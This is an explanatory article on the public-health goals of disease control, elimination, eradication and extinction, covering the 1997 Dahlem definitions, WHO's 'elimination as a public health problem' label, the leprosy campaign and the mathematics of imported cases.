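# Control, elimination, eradication and extinction as public-health goals, and as goals for copies of AI models

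## The five goals defined at the Dahlem Workshop in 1997

Control, elimination, eradication and extinction are goals that governments and health agencies set for their work against infectious diseases. Each has its own definition in public health, though people often use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. The definitions determine how far a disease must decline, where, and whether the work can ever stop. Those in general use come from the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases, a meeting of specialists in Berlin in March 1997. The participants split elimination in two, which made five goals: control, elimination of disease, elimination of infection, eradication and extinction. Dowdle set out all five in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. Cohen, Moonen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the history of these terms in malaria work in *How absolute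 is zero?* and found that most of the field still accepted Dowdle's wording. People can set the same goals for an AI model, which exists in copies as a pathogen does, but whether the goals make sense there depends on exactly what each one requires.

### The terms behind the definitions

A pathogen is the organism or virus that causes an infection. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Glossary* defines infection as the invasion of a host's body tissues by a pathogen, whether or not disease follows. Disease is the illness itself. A carrier has the pathogen and can pass it on without showing signs of illness, so many people in a village can be infected even when no one appears ill.

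Incidence is the number of new cases that appear over a period, and prevalence is the number of cases that exist at a given time. If thirty people in a town carry a lifelong infection and nobody has caught it this year, the prevalence is thirty and the year's incidence is zero.

Transmission is the passage of a pathogen to a new host. A pathogen's reservoir is where it normally lives and multiplies, which may be people, animals or the environment. A pathogen whose only reservoir is people dies out once people stop infecting one another, while one that lives in soil does not. Importation is the arrival of an infection from outside the area.

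The reproduction number is the average number of further cases that one case causes. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, give the usual interpretation, that an outbreak should continue if the number is above 1 and end if it is below 1. The "basic" number assumes a population in which nobody has any protection. It depends on how often people meet as well as on the pathogen, which is why one review of measles found plausible values from 3.7 to 203.3. The reproduction number under control is the average while current measures are in force. Vaccination changes this number but not the basic one.

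*Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on the elimination of infectious diseases, includes a simple rule among its definitions: the number under control is the basic number multiplied by the share of people whom the measures leave unprotected. Suppose the basic number is 4. Ten cases lead to 40, and those to 160. If a vaccine protects 85% of people, the number under control is 4 × 0.15, or 0.6. Then 100 cases lead to 60, those to 36, and the infection eventually dies out. Delamater and colleagues stress that the number has no unit of time, so it doesn't show whether the next cases will appear tomorrow or in three months.

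### The campaigns before 1997, and the meeting

In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated. Henderson, who had spent nearly 15 years on the smallpox campaign, pointed out in *Eradication* that it was the fifth attempt to eradicate a disease worldwide. The failed attempts included those against malaria, yellow fever and yaws.

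The yaws campaign is the clearest example of the harm that loosely defined goals could do. Yaws is a bacterial disease of the skin and bones. Eradicating it required ending infection, but the campaign targeted only visible disease. From about 1955, health workers in 46 countries examined some 160 million people for visible signs of yaws and treated 50 million of them with penicillin. Nobody carried out surveillance for the first ten years. When researchers later took blood samples, they found that infections without symptoms were far more common than anyone had recognised, which made eradication unachievable.

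The malaria campaign was a much bigger failure. Henderson reports that over about 15 years it took more than a third of WHO's total spending, and that the United States alone contributed nearly a billion dollars. The area the campaign was meant to cover was unclear. It aimed to eradicate malaria worldwide, but Cohen and colleagues report that by 1964 it covered only about 3.2% of the people at risk in Africa.

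Better definitions alone would not have saved either campaign. Henderson blames the lack of pilot projects and research, and mentions vocabulary only when describing what came afterwards. A month after the smallpox declaration, experts met at the Fogarty International Center in the United States to discuss which disease to target next. The nominations included urban rabies, gum disease and leprosy. Some speakers talked of eradication, some of elimination, and some of elimination "as a public health problem", a phrase that Henderson evidently found hard to define. In print, too, "eradication" could mean anything from the extinction of a pathogen to the end of transmission in one district. The choice of targets was becoming a practical matter by 1993, when an international task force reviewed more than 80 candidate diseases and judged six of them eradicable.

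The Berlin workshop ran from 16 to 22 March 1997. Walter Dowdle, of the Task Force for Child Survival and Development in Atlanta, and Donald Hopkins, the chief strategist of the campaign against guinea-worm disease, chaired it and edited the resulting book, *The eradication of infectious diseases* (Dowdle and Hopkins, 1998). Its contributors included veterans of the smallpox and polio campaigns, mathematical modellers and economists. Henderson did not write a chapter. He had argued in 1980 that no other disease was then a suitable candidate for eradication, and he writes that the organisers of later meetings on the subject stopped inviting him.

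Dahlem conferences had an unusual format. Mantoura, in *The Dahlem Format Deserves Imitation*, describes earlier ones as gatherings of about 40 people at which nobody read a paper aloud. Members wrote background papers in advance, and the days went on group discussion of four subthemes. The 1997 workshop also had four questions:

1. How should eradication be defined, and what are its biological criteria?
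2. By what criteria should anyone estimate its costs and benefits?
3. Which societal and political criteria does it have to meet?
4. When and how should a programme go ahead?

The book that Dowdle and Hopkins edited has a group report on each. The five definitions belong to the opening question.

### The five definitions

Control means bringing a disease down to a "locally acceptable level" by deliberate effort and keeping it there with continuing measures. The reduction can be in new cases, existing cases, illness or deaths. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal diseases. No country expects to be rid of them, but clean water and treatment make them much less deadly.

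Elimination of disease means that deliberate effort has reduced new cases of a particular illness to zero within a defined area, and that measures continue. The example is neonatal tetanus, which newborn babies catch when bacteria from soil or dirt enter the wound of the umbilical cord. Vaccinating mothers and cutting the cord cleanly protects the babies, but the bacteria remain in the environment. The example illustrates the definition well, but participants at a 1998 conference in Atlanta, which used the Dahlem definitions, concluded that strict elimination of neonatal tetanus "cannot be guaranteed". CDC's *News and Notes* (1998) reports that they thought WHO's target of fewer than one case per 1,000 live births in every district was attainable. Because that target allows some cases, it is a form of control under the Dahlem definitions.

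Elimination of infection also applies to a defined area, but it requires zero new infections with a given pathogen, including infections that cause no illness. Measures continue here too, for the narrower purpose of preventing transmission from becoming re-established. Dowdle's examples are measles and poliomyelitis.

Eradication is the permanent reduction of new infections to zero worldwide, again by deliberate effort, after which the measures are no longer needed. Smallpox is the example. *The challenging concept of eradication* (Caplan and Mamo, 2024) reports that public health around the world uses this wording, but links it to the 1980 smallpox announcement, whereas Dowdle presents it as the workshop's.

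Extinction means that the pathogen no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. Dowdle gives no example because there was none. Even the smallpox virus survives in laboratory stocks.

Every definition except that of extinction contains the phrase "as a result of deliberate efforts", so a disease that fades away by itself does not count as eliminated or eradicated. Elimination and eradication require zero incidence, but people who caught a lifelong infection years ago may still carry it in an area with no new infections. Such carriers matter most for eradication, which must be permanent, because one of them could infect others.

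According to Dowdle, the goals differ in whether they target the disease or the infection, how far it must be reduced, over what area, and whether measures must continue.

| Goal | Disease or infection? | How far must it fall? | Over what area? | Must measures continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease | To a locally acceptable level | Local | Yes |
| Elimination of disease | Disease | To zero new cases | A defined area | Yes |
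| Elimination of infection | Infection | To zero new infections | A defined area | Yes, to keep transmission from returning |
| Eradication | Infection | To zero new infections, permanently | The world | No |
| Extinction | The pathogen itself | To no pathogen at all | The world, laboratories included | Not stated; nothing is left to act against |

Elimination of infection and eradication differ in the area they cover and in whether measures against the infection must continue, and the second difference follows from the first. A country free of an infection has to continue its measures because the infection can arrive from somewhere else. When no infection remains anywhere, it cannot be imported, and the measures can stop.

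Extinction fits the four questions less neatly because it also concerns stored specimens. A sealed vial in a freezer adds nothing to the incidence of infection, so the world can eradicate a disease while laboratories keep the pathogen.

### One disease on an island

Grey fever is an invented virus that is common both on an island of 10,000 people and on the mainland, which is connected to the island by ferry. People are its only reservoir. One in four infected people falls ill, and the others have no symptoms but still pass it on. With no measures in force, the island has 1,000 new infections and 250 illnesses a year.

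The island's nurses begin by isolating the sick and teaching everyone to wash their hands. New infections drop to 80 a year and illnesses to 20, a level the islanders decide is acceptable. The islanders have achieved control, but illnesses will climb back towards 250 a year if the nurses stop.

Then a company brings out a yearly tablet that prevents the fever but not the infection. Every islander takes it and nobody falls ill. The island has eliminated the disease, but blood tests would still find about 80 new infections a year. A doctor who counted only patients would miss all of them, as the yaws workers did. If the islanders went a year without tablets, the fever would return.

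The islanders then receive a vaccine against the infection itself. Grey fever has a basic reproduction number of 4, and the vaccine protects 85 islanders in 100, so the reproduction number with vaccination is 0.6 and the chains of infection run out. Blood tests find no new infections, so the island has eliminated the infection and the islanders no longer need the tablets. An infected traveller occasionally arrives by ferry, but the nurses isolate them before anyone else catches the virus. Vaccination must continue because newborns have no protection. If more than 25 islanders in 100 are unprotected, the reproduction number rises above 1 again, and a single infected traveller whom the nurses miss can start an epidemic.

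Grey fever is eradicated when the mainland and every other country also stop it spreading, and nobody anywhere catches it again. The island's count of new infections stays at zero, but ferries can no longer bring the virus, so the nurses stop vaccinating and stop meeting passengers. A generation later, most islanders have no protection, and they need none as long as the virus stays in the freezers of the few laboratories that kept samples.

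Grey fever becomes extinct when those laboratories destroy every sample. The island's figures again stay the same, but the islanders no longer face their one remaining danger, that the disease could escape from a freezer into a population without immunity.

An islander who only counted patients could not tell elimination of disease from elimination of infection, eradication or extinction. Blood tests could show that infection had been eliminated on the island, but not whether the pathogen had been eradicated or was extinct. Confirming eradication requires evidence from the rest of the world, and confirming extinction also requires checking every freezer that might hold samples of the pathogen.

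### Why the list is not a single ladder

Dowdle calls the five goals a hierarchy, and they nearly are one, in that reaching a higher goal largely achieves those below it. Eradication means that infection has been eliminated in every country. An area with no new infections will also have no new disease, except in people who were infected earlier.

The order of the goals is much weaker from the bottom up, because a programme may skip a goal or be unable to go beyond it. Grey fever went through a stage of zero disease with continuing infection only because the tablet arrived before the vaccine. Measles programmes have no such stage, since the same vaccine prevents both the infection and the illness. For neonatal tetanus, elimination of disease is the highest achievable goal. Babies do not catch tetanus from one another, so there is no chain of transmission to break, and the bacteria would remain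 in the soil even if every district eliminated the disease.

Reaching one goal also does not show that the goal above it is possible. Elimination in one place proves that the tools work there, as Dowdle notes, but good sanitation and strong health services may have contributed much to the success, and other places may have neither. The Atlanta conference also separated the two goals, recommending river blindness, a disease caused by a parasitic worm, as a candidate for elimination but not for eradication within the next 10 to 15 years.

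Dowdle extends control and elimination to noninfectious diseases. A health ministry can aim to control lead poisoning or iodine deficiency, or to have no cases in its own country, but the remaining goals do not apply because these conditions involve no pathogen.

Dowdle and Henderson disagree about whether a programme should aim for the highest goal it can reach. Dowdle regards elimination and eradication as the ultimate goals of public health and asks only whether this generation or a later one will reach them. Henderson thought this was the wrong way to plan. He expected nobody then alive to see the eradication of tuberculosis, leprosy or vitamin A deficiency, but believed that community-wide campaigns could achieve far more against them than one-to-one treatment was achieving, and he warned against fixing on "a few eradication dreams". Henderson has the stronger case, at least on neonatal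 tetanus. As long as the bacteria live in soil, keeping cases at zero requires continued measures, but eradication, by Dowdle's definition, requires that those measures can end.

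## Control, and the label "elimination as a public health problem"

Control is the only one of the five goals that allows some disease to remain indefinitely in the area where a programme works. Much of the work that health agencies call elimination is also control. WHO uses the label "elimination as a public health problem" for pushing a disease below a set threshold, which is usually above zero.

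### The definition, clause by clause

Dowdle defines control as reducing disease to a "locally acceptable level" but doesn't specify who has to accept that level or how they should choose it. In practice, governments and international agencies pick a number. Khawar, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, mention that England aims for fewer than 100 new HIV cases a year by 2030, and that Australia aimed to cut HIV infections by 90% between 2010 and 2025. A target like England's reflects a judgement about how much illness is tolerable, given the cost of preventing more, rather than anything in the biology of HIV.

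The level has to be set locally because countries start with different disease rates. A 90% reduction takes a country with 500 cases per 100,000 people down to 50, and a country with 10 down to 1. WHO therefore encourages governments to adapt its global percentage targets. The worst-affected countries have not always had much say in setting global targets. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* (Bhatia, Enoch and colleagues, 2019) reports that only three countries in sub-Saharan Africa were present as full members when the World Health Assembly adopted malaria eradication in 1955.

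A programme can also choose which figure to reduce. WHO's plan for controlling schistosomiasis, a disease caused by freshwater worms, was to bring the prevalence of heavy infections below 5%, with no threshold for light ones. A programme can succeed on one figure and fail on another, as the leprosy campaign did.

Control also requires "deliberate efforts". Leprosy became rarer in Europe after the late Middle Ages. *The Global Campaign to Eliminate Leprosy* (Rinaldi, 2005) describes a theory that tuberculosis caused this decline, either by giving people some immunity to leprosy or by killing those who already had it. If either explanation is right, the decline doesn't count as control, because it didn't result from deliberate efforts.

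Most declines in disease have more than one cause. After the Second World War, tuberculosis fell by about 10% a year in industialised countries, which had new drugs and wider access to health care but also less crowded homes and better food. If the staff of a tuberculosis programme credit it with the whole decline, they will misjudge what would happen if it closed.

### Why control has no finishing point

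When an infection stays at a steady low level, each case leads on average to about one more, so the reproduction number under control is close to 1. If control measures stop, the number rises above 1 and cases increase again. Malaria, for example, resurged for two decades after WHO abandoned its eradication campaign in 1969. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the resurgence to programmes losing money and skilled staff, and say that wars and political turmoil made it worse.

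There are exceptions. Europe and North America could relax their measures against malaria because economic development and changes to the environment had made transmission harder. Some infections also die out without further help once they fall below a certain level. *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals* (Hollingsworth, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reviews models of several such infections, including lymphatic filariasis, a worm infection that mosquitoes spread and that can cause severe swelling of the limbs. A small amount of remaining infection may die out where mosquitoes bite people less often, but can start a resurgence where they bite more often. In one model, calibrated to 22 places, the chance of a return without mosquito control was between 69% and 100%. A programme can safely stop before infection reaches zero only if infection has fallen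 below that level, which varies from place to place.

Health ministries have to fund control permanently, and the spending becomes harder to defend as control succeeds. The last cases tend to be among people whom health services struggle to reach, so each further case costs more to prevent. The malaria campaign had this difficulty in its later years, when it was still spending heavily although far fewer people were falling ill.

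Surveillance also has to continue, because a ministry that stops looking for cases cannot tell whether the disease is still at the level it accepted. Cutting surveillance can even make the disease appear less common, because health workers find fewer patients when they search less.

Control also has no point at which anyone can announce success. Khawar and colleagues found that WHO has formal procedures for certifying eradication, for verifying that transmission has stopped in a country, and for validating elimination as a public health problem, but found none for control.

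### Nine goals for 27 conditions

To compare WHO's goals with the Dahlem definitions, Khawar and colleagues searched WHO's document repository for publications from 2008 to 2022 with some form of "eliminate" or "eradicate" in the title. They also searched WHO's website in its six official languages. The searches returned 219 documents on eradication and 429 on elimination. The team then checked reference lists and asked WHO's headquarters for anything they had missed. The final 55 documents contained nine different goals for 27 infectious conditions.

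By the 1997 definitions, six of the nine goals were forms of control, two were elimination and one was eradication. All the thresholds below come from the review.

| WHO's goal | 1997 category | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide permanent reduction to zero | Eradication | Polio: zero cases |
| Interruption of transmission | Elimination | River blindness: zero new cases in a country |
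| Interruption of endemic transmission | Elimination | Measles: zero endemic cases in a region |
| Elimination as a public health problem | Control | Soil-transmitted worms: moderate or heavy infections in under 2% of children |
| Elimination of mother-to-child transmission as a public health problem | Control | Syphilis: at most 50 new cases per 100,000 live births |
| Elimination as a public health threat | Control | Hepatitis C: 5 new cases per 100,000 people a year by 2030 |
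| Pre-elimination | Control | Tuberculosis in low-incidence countries: under 10 cases per million people by 2035 |
| End of disease epidemic | Control | Gonorrhoea: 8.23 million new cases a year worldwide by 2030 |
| Disease control | Control | Schistosomiasis: heavy infections below 5% |

A goal's name can differ greatly from what the goal requires. Under the gonorrhoea target, the world could "end the epidemic" and still have more than eight million new cases a year.

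The review's classification holds for the label in general, but a few of its thresholds are zero. The target for rabies is zero human deaths in a country. Rabies kills almost everyone who falls ill with it, so a country that meets the target has come close to eliminating the disease in people, even if its dogs still carry the virus. For Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America, the label combines stopping transmission by four of the six routes with controlling it by the other two.

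Eight of the documents define "elimination as a public health problem" as meeting the measurable targets that WHO has set for a disease, after which work must continue to keep meeting them. Critics object more to the word "elimination" than to the targets. The Carter Center, an American charity that works on several neglected diseases, describes the label as an "arbitrarily defined" level of disease control. It uses leprosy as its example and gives the threshold as an incidence, whereas WHO's threshold is a prevalence. Much of the trouble with the leprosy campaign came from the difference between incidence and prevalence.

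### Leprosy before and after the threshold

Leprosy is a bacterial disease that damages the skin and nerves. Symptoms usually appear five to ten years after infection. Since 1982, doctors have been able to cure it with a combination of antibiotics, though the drugs cannot undo the disabilities that nerve damage has caused.

In 1991 the World Health Assembly resolved to eliminate leprosy as a public health problem by 2000, which it defined as reducing prevalence to below one case per 10,000 people. Bhatia and colleagues say that WHO chose this threshold arbitrarily and with little consultation. Its supporters expected that transmission would eventually stop once prevalence was that low, but they had no modelling or other evidence to support this.

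The campaign counted only patients then receiving treatment, so the figure depended on how long treatment lasted. Suppose a country finds 1,000 new patients every year. Shortening treatment from two years to six months would cut the number on the register from about 2,000 to about 500. Prevalence would fall by three-quarters, even though as many people caught leprosy as before. Piet Feenstra of the Royal Tropical Institute in Amsterdam told Rinaldi that most of the recorded decline came from shorter treatment and from removing cured or absent patients from the registers.

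WHO announced in 2000 that the world had met the target. WHO had calculated the global rate by dividing the number of patients by the world's population, including countries with almost no leprosy. Some countries took longer to meet the target. *Elimination of Leprosy as a public health problem by 2000 AD* reports that 108 of the 122 countries where leprosy had been endemic were below the threshold by the end of 2000, and 116 by the end of 2005.

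The number of new cases did not follow the same trend. Rinaldi gives 560,646 for 1994, 804,357 for 1998 and 513,798 for 2003. These counts depend on how hard health workers search, so the peak in 1998 doesn't prove that more people were catching leprosy. But the counts show no sign that transmission was stopping.

By then WHO had fallen out with some of its partners. The federation of anti-leprosy charities, ILEP, had always criticised the focus on elimination, and in 2001 the alliance running the campaign expelled it. Two years later, independent evaluators invited by WHO recommended dropping the goal in favour of controlling leprosy, preventing nerve damage and helping people with disabilities. WHO gave up the one-in-10,000 target in 2007.

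Malawi had reached the threshold early, at the end of 1994. *Burden of leprosy in Malawi* reports that WHO then concentrated its special support on countries still above the threshold, and that the British charity Lepra gradually withdrew its money and technical help between 1996 and 2009. Case finding, treatment and record-keeping suffered. When researchers later looked for patients in four districts, they found high numbers of cases in some of them.

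India announced in January 2006 that it had eliminated leprosy as a public health problem. According to *Leprosy trends at a tertiary care hospital in Mumbai, India*, many people took "elimination" to mean eradication, and leprosy became a low priority for funders, planners and health workers. The same year, the government ordered an end to all active searching for cases. Health workers still found 125,785 new cases in 2014–15. Children made up 9% of them, a sign of recent transmission, since a child cannot have caught the disease decades ago.

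India has remained below the threshold. For 2024–25, *Grade 2 Disability in Leprosy in the Post-Elimination Era* gives a prevalence of 0.57 per 10,000 people and 7 new cases per 100,000. The second figure equals 0.7 per 10,000, so the register held fewer people than doctors had diagnosed in the previous twelve months. The government found 91,783 new cases in 2025–26, nearly half of them in five states, according to Jyoti, in *Leprosy Lingers In India’s Pockets; Govt Pushes Localised Strategy*. That is 27% fewer than in 2014–15, but still a large number for a disease that India officially eliminated two decades ago.

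WHO now has a more demanding goal for leprosy of zero new locally acquired cases in each country. WHO's *Global leprosy (Hansen disease) update, 2024* mentions two lessons from the earlier campaign: elimination has to be built up from districts and regions rather than from national averages, and surveillance must stay strong afterwards. Health services worldwide found 172,717 new cases in 2024, down from 182,815 the year before, according to *January 2026* (2026), a notice from ISS, Italy's national health institute. If cases keep falling at the 2024 rate of 5.5% a year, there will be about 123,000 in 2030, almost twice WHO's target of 62,500. WHO has since published its data for 2025, which Lepra's *Beyond the headline* calls "a mixed picture".

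### The case against the label

Hollingsworth and colleagues, who model neglected tropical diseases, complain that the definitions have become "somewhat corrupted". What people now call elimination is control by the 1997 wording, which the modellers call "potentially dangerous". Most of the diseases they studied were approaching their thresholds, but the models indicated that measures would have to continue to keep them there. If funders hear "elimination" and reduce their support, progress will at best stall, and at worst the disease will rebound. The modellers want WHO to consider moving its targets closer to zero.

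A national threshold can also hide a local problem. One of the models, fitted to data from India, Brazil and Indonesia, predicted that leprosy would fall below the threshold nationally by 2020 but persist in badly affected regions with millions of inhabitants.

There is good evidence that the label misleads funders. In Malawi, outside support shrank after the country met the elimination threshold, and in India the government itself stopped searching for cases. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that talk of elimination also reduced scientific interest in leprosy. The *International Journal of Leprosy* closed in 2005, and work on vaccines largely stalled.

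The evidence for a rebound is much weaker. The Malawi survey found patients whom the programme had missed, but it didn't show that leprosy had increased. Worldwide, the annual count of new cases fell from about 514,000 in 2003 to a little over 200,000 and then stayed there for years, so "stalled" is a better description than "rebounded".

Some of that fall may be due to less searching. Visible disability is a useful check, because when health workers find patients late, more of them already have damaged hands, feet or eyes. Bhatia and colleagues report no decrease in the rate of such disability between 2010 and 2013, although WHO was aiming for a 35% cut. According to Sasakawa Leprosy Initiative's *Commentary on Global Leprosy Update 2024*, 9,157 new patients, or about one in 19, had serious disability in 2024. By contrast, *Epidemiological review of leprosy in WHO's Western Pacific Region*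 found that both case rates and the share of patients with disability fell between 1991 and 2019, so the region's decline in cases was probably not just a result of missed diagnoses.

Khawar and colleagues cite tuberculosis as another warning. They attribute its resurgence in affluent countries in the 1990s to overconfident predictions and the spending cuts that followed. But Bhatia and colleagues link the worldwide rise in reported tuberculosis in those years to HIV and the collapse of the Soviet Union, so it is hard to say how much overconfidence contributed.

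### The case for the label

A single number with a deadline is easy to explain to a finance minister, and it can be achievable even when zero is not feasible. Bhatia and colleagues criticise the leprosy target, but they credit it with putting the disease "firmly on the global health agenda" and helping health workers to find and cure many patients. Countries received the drugs free, and by 2005 some 13 to 14 million people had been cured. WHO's leprosy strategy for 2016–2020, by contrast, had three pillars, six guiding principles and 23 performance indicators. No leprosy target set after 1991 has attracted new money in the same way.

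Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, is a more recent success under the label. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Uneven And Fragile Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases* that cases have fallen by 98% since 1999, that 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease by June 2026, and that Togo had become the first to eliminate four. Countries can join that list by meeting a threshold above zero, which gives their governments an achievement to announce and compete over.

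It is uncertain how much of this the label achieved. The leprosy drugs arrived nine years before the target was set, and recorded prevalence had already fallen considerably by the end of the 1980s. Donors might have paid for an effective cure whatever the goal was called. The language of elimination has not protected budgets lately, either. CIDRAP's *WHO highlights major progress as 63 nations report eliminating at least 1* reports that resources for neglected tropical diseases are about 30% below their pre-COVID-19 level, and WHO considers lack of finance the biggest barrier to further progress.

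The two sides are mostly describing different periods. The leprosy target attracted money and attention while countries were trying to reach it, and support fell away once they had. A threshold above zero is a useful milestone, provided that funders commit in advance to paying for the years after it. The word "elimination" makes that commitment harder to obtain, and by 1998 it had caused enough confusion that some specialists proposed dropping it. Khawar and colleagues suggest calling the goal "an advanced level of control" instead. That would be accurate, but nobody knows whether governments and drug companies would have given as much to the leprosy campaign under that name.

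## Elimination: zero cases in one area while the threat remains outside

Elimination means reducing cases of a disease to zero within a defined area, whereas control accepts an agreed level of disease. The source of the disease still exists after elimination, so the measures have to continue. For neonatal tetanus the source is soil within the area, and for measles it is infected people in other countries, so the two diseases need quite different programmes.

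### Protecting people and removing the pathogen

Each baby's risk of tetanus depends on its own protection, not on how many other babies are ill, so a programme that protects most babies does not lower the risk for the rest. Suppose a district has 10,000 births a year and one unprotected baby in 200 catches tetanus. With no programme, 50 babies fall ill each year. If health workers protect 90% of babies, five fall ill each year, and if they protect 99%, one falls ill every two years.

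Measles spreads only from person to person, so vaccinating one child also lowers the risk to others. Once transmission in an area ends, even unvaccinated children stop catching measles, because nobody nearby has it. Eliminating measles removes the pathogen from the area, unlike eliminating neonatal tetanus, which protects people from a pathogen that is still there.

The two programmes also fail differently when vaccination stops. In the district, tetanus returns as soon as unprotected mothers give birth. In a measles-free country, measles returns only when an infected traveller arrives, which may take months or years. By then there may be enough unprotected children for a large epidemic.

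Elimination of disease can apply both to pathogens that live in soil and to those that pass between people. Cohen and colleagues reproduce a definition from the 1993 task force on eradication, which counted neonatal tetanus as a disease that people could eliminate "while the microbe remains at large". The task force also mentioned preventing one effect of an infection, such as blindness from trachoma, a bacterial eye disease. Trachoma passes between people, so a programme could try to end the infection, but it can prevent the blindness without ending the infection.

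A programme against neonatal tetanus can check its results by counting sick babies, but proving that an infection has gone may take blood tests. For malaria, Cohen and colleagues suggest surveys showing that no child under two has antibodies to the parasite. Older people may have antibodies from an infection years ago, but a child under two can only have been infected recently.

### Why imported cases make literal zero so rare

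Dowdle's definition requires zero new infections in the area. Taken literally, this means a country fails whenever a traveller infects one person there. The malaria campaign of the 1950s and 1960s avoided this problem by classifying cases by how people were infected. Imported cases were people infected abroad. Introduced cases were people infected locally from an imported case. Anyone infected later in the chain was an indigenous case. The campaign aimed for zero indigenous cases and accepted some introduced ones.

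Many later definitions of malaria elimination dropped the distinction and required zero locally caught cases of any sort. In practice WHO was less strict, and under its 2007 rules it could certify a country malaria-free after three years without a cluster of three or more linked local cases.

Cohen and colleagues calculated how many local cases a country should expect. Let R be the reproduction number under control, and suppose it is below 1. One imported case leads on average to R local cases. Each of those leads to R more, which makes R² in the second generation, R³ in the third, and so on. The total, T, is:

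T = R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying both sides by R gives:

RT = R² + R³ + R⁴ + …

The second line contains everything in the first except the opening R. Subtracting it therefore leaves T − RT = R, and so:

T = R/(1 − R)

The table shows the result for three values of R. The last column gives the chance that an imported case infects anyone, if the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent random events. Under this distribution, the chance that a case infects no one is e^(−R), where e is about 2.718.

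| R | Average local cases per imported case | Chance of at least one onward infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 59% |

The total rises steeply as R approaches 1. At 0.95 it is already 19 local cases for each imported one.

Suppose a country imports 1,000 cases of malaria a year and has an R of 0.25. The imported cases infect about 250 people, who infect about 62 more, who infect about 16, and so on, for a total of about 333 local cases a year. Yet malaria cannot sustain itself there. If infected travellers stopped arriving, the remaining chains of transmission would soon die out.

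In a country with only ten imported cases a year and the same R, the chance that none of them infects anybody is about 8%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that zero local transmission is "essentially impossible" for every country, which is too strong for places with very few infected visitors. An island with two imported cases a year would have a 61% chance of a year without local cases, though its chance of ten such years in a row would be under 1%.

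The United States had about 1,200 imported cases of malaria a year when Cohen and colleagues were writing. Between 1957 and 2003 it had 63 local outbreaks, totalling 156 cases. Three people caught malaria in Virginia in 2002 and eight in Florida in 2003, although it was no longer endemic, meaning that it no longer sustained itself there. With about 1,200 imported cases a year, R would have to be about 0.04 to keep the yearly chance of a three-case cluster below 25%. Doctors would have to treat nearly every infected traveller before a mosquito bit them.

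The calculation leaves out a good deal of variation. Some travellers arrive in places with many mosquitoes and others in places with none, and for many infections a few people cause most of the spread. These differences change the chances in the table's last column, because more imported cases then cause no further cases and a few start larger outbreaks. They don't change the average of R/(1 − R), as long as R is the right average for both the people who bring the infection in and those who catch it from them.

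Aiming for exactly zero cases can also waste money. A 1960 account of the malaria campaign, which Cohen and colleagues quote, describes a few programmes that took "zero" literally and sprayed insecticide for longer than necessary. In Zanzibar, where estimates of imported cases ranged from 1,000 to nearly 13,000 a year, a 2009 assessment found that preventing every local infection would cost far more than control for the foreseeable future. Ending endemic transmission while tolerating a few local cases looked much more affordable.

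### Definitions that allow for imports

De Serres and colleagues (2000), in *Epidemiology of transmissible diseases after elimination*, proposed calling a disease eliminated when sustained transmission cannot occur and any spread from imported cases will end "naturally, without intervention". They based this definition on the potential for spread rather than the number of cases, pointing out that a complete absence of cases would require everyone to be immune, which is costly and unrealistic.

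A health ministry can estimate R from the share of its cases that are imported. Each imported case leads to an average of R/(1 − R) local cases, for a total of 1/(1 − R) including itself, so the imported share is 1 − R. If 40 in every 100 cases are imported, R is about 0.6. De Serres and colleagues, who used measles in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom as examples, also recommend looking at outbreak sizes, because large outbreaks become more common as R approaches 1.

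The United States easily met this definition in the years after 2000. *Assessment of the status of measles elimination in the United States* estimated R for 2001–2014 by four methods and got 0.72, 0.66, 0.45 and 0.63. The last method measured how far measles spread before health workers intervened, so it comes closest to the condition that outbreaks end without help. *Impact of public health responses* found that most measles introductions into the country caused no further infections, but that responding to outbreaks still had benefits.

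Cohen and colleagues kept the word "elimination" for malaria but put another state below it. They describe three states:

- In "controlled low-endemic malaria", malaria is no longer a major burden, but it would continue even if nobody brought in new infections.
- In "controlled non-endemic malaria", it would die out without imports, but so many infections arrive that some local transmission is inevitable.
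- In "elimination", local transmission is also below a threshold at which the risk of malaria re-establishing itself is very small, and the country has the means and the commitment to keep it there.

One suggested test for the middle state is fewer than one local case per imported case, which means an R below 0.5. An R just below 1 would in theory be enough to eliminate the infection, but it would take too long. *Towards the endgame and beyond* estimates that elimination takes twice as long at an R of 0.75 as at 0.5.

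The threshold for elimination would depend on how many local cases a country's health service could safely manage. In one example, a country imports 1,000 malaria cases a year and can safely manage about 50 indigenous ones. It would need an R of about 0.2, which gives 200 introduced and 50 indigenous cases. With an R of 0.25, it would have about 83 indigenous cases and remain in the middle state. But if its neighbours reduced their malaria and its imports fell to 600, it would have about 50 indigenous cases with R still at 0.25 and no change in its own measures.

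Both proposals improve on counting cases and checking for zero. De Serres and colleagues' definition separates countries that are safe from those that have only been lucky. A remote island might have no measles for years while its vaccination rate collapsed, and case counts wouldn't reveal the danger until somebody brought the virus in. Cohen and colleagues' middle state is for countries that have stopped endemic malaria but border on countries that haven't. If the only categories were control and literal zero, they would be grouped with places where malaria is still endemic.

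A threshold for elimination makes the goal look more like control, because someone again has to decide how many cases are acceptable. But if the borders closed, the disease would persist under control, whereas it would die out in both of the other states.

Both approaches also depend on good records. If doctors don't ask patients about recent travel, or never find the traveller who started an outbreak, they will count too many cases as local and overestimate R. A limit that suits malaria also may not suit another disease. Three of the four estimates of R for measles in the United States are above 0.5, so by those estimates the country had more local cases than imported ones while it held elimination status. Measles chains die out much faster than malaria chains with the same R, because people recover from measles within weeks, while an untreated malaria infection can last for months.

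### How the Americas verify measles elimination

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, verifies elimination with the help of an independent commission of experts. According to PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, a country must show that endemic transmission has been absent for at least 12 months, that vaccination coverage is high, and that its health service can find suspected cases quickly and respond to outbreaks. The commission reviews the country's evidence and makes a recommendation, and PAHO's director decides.

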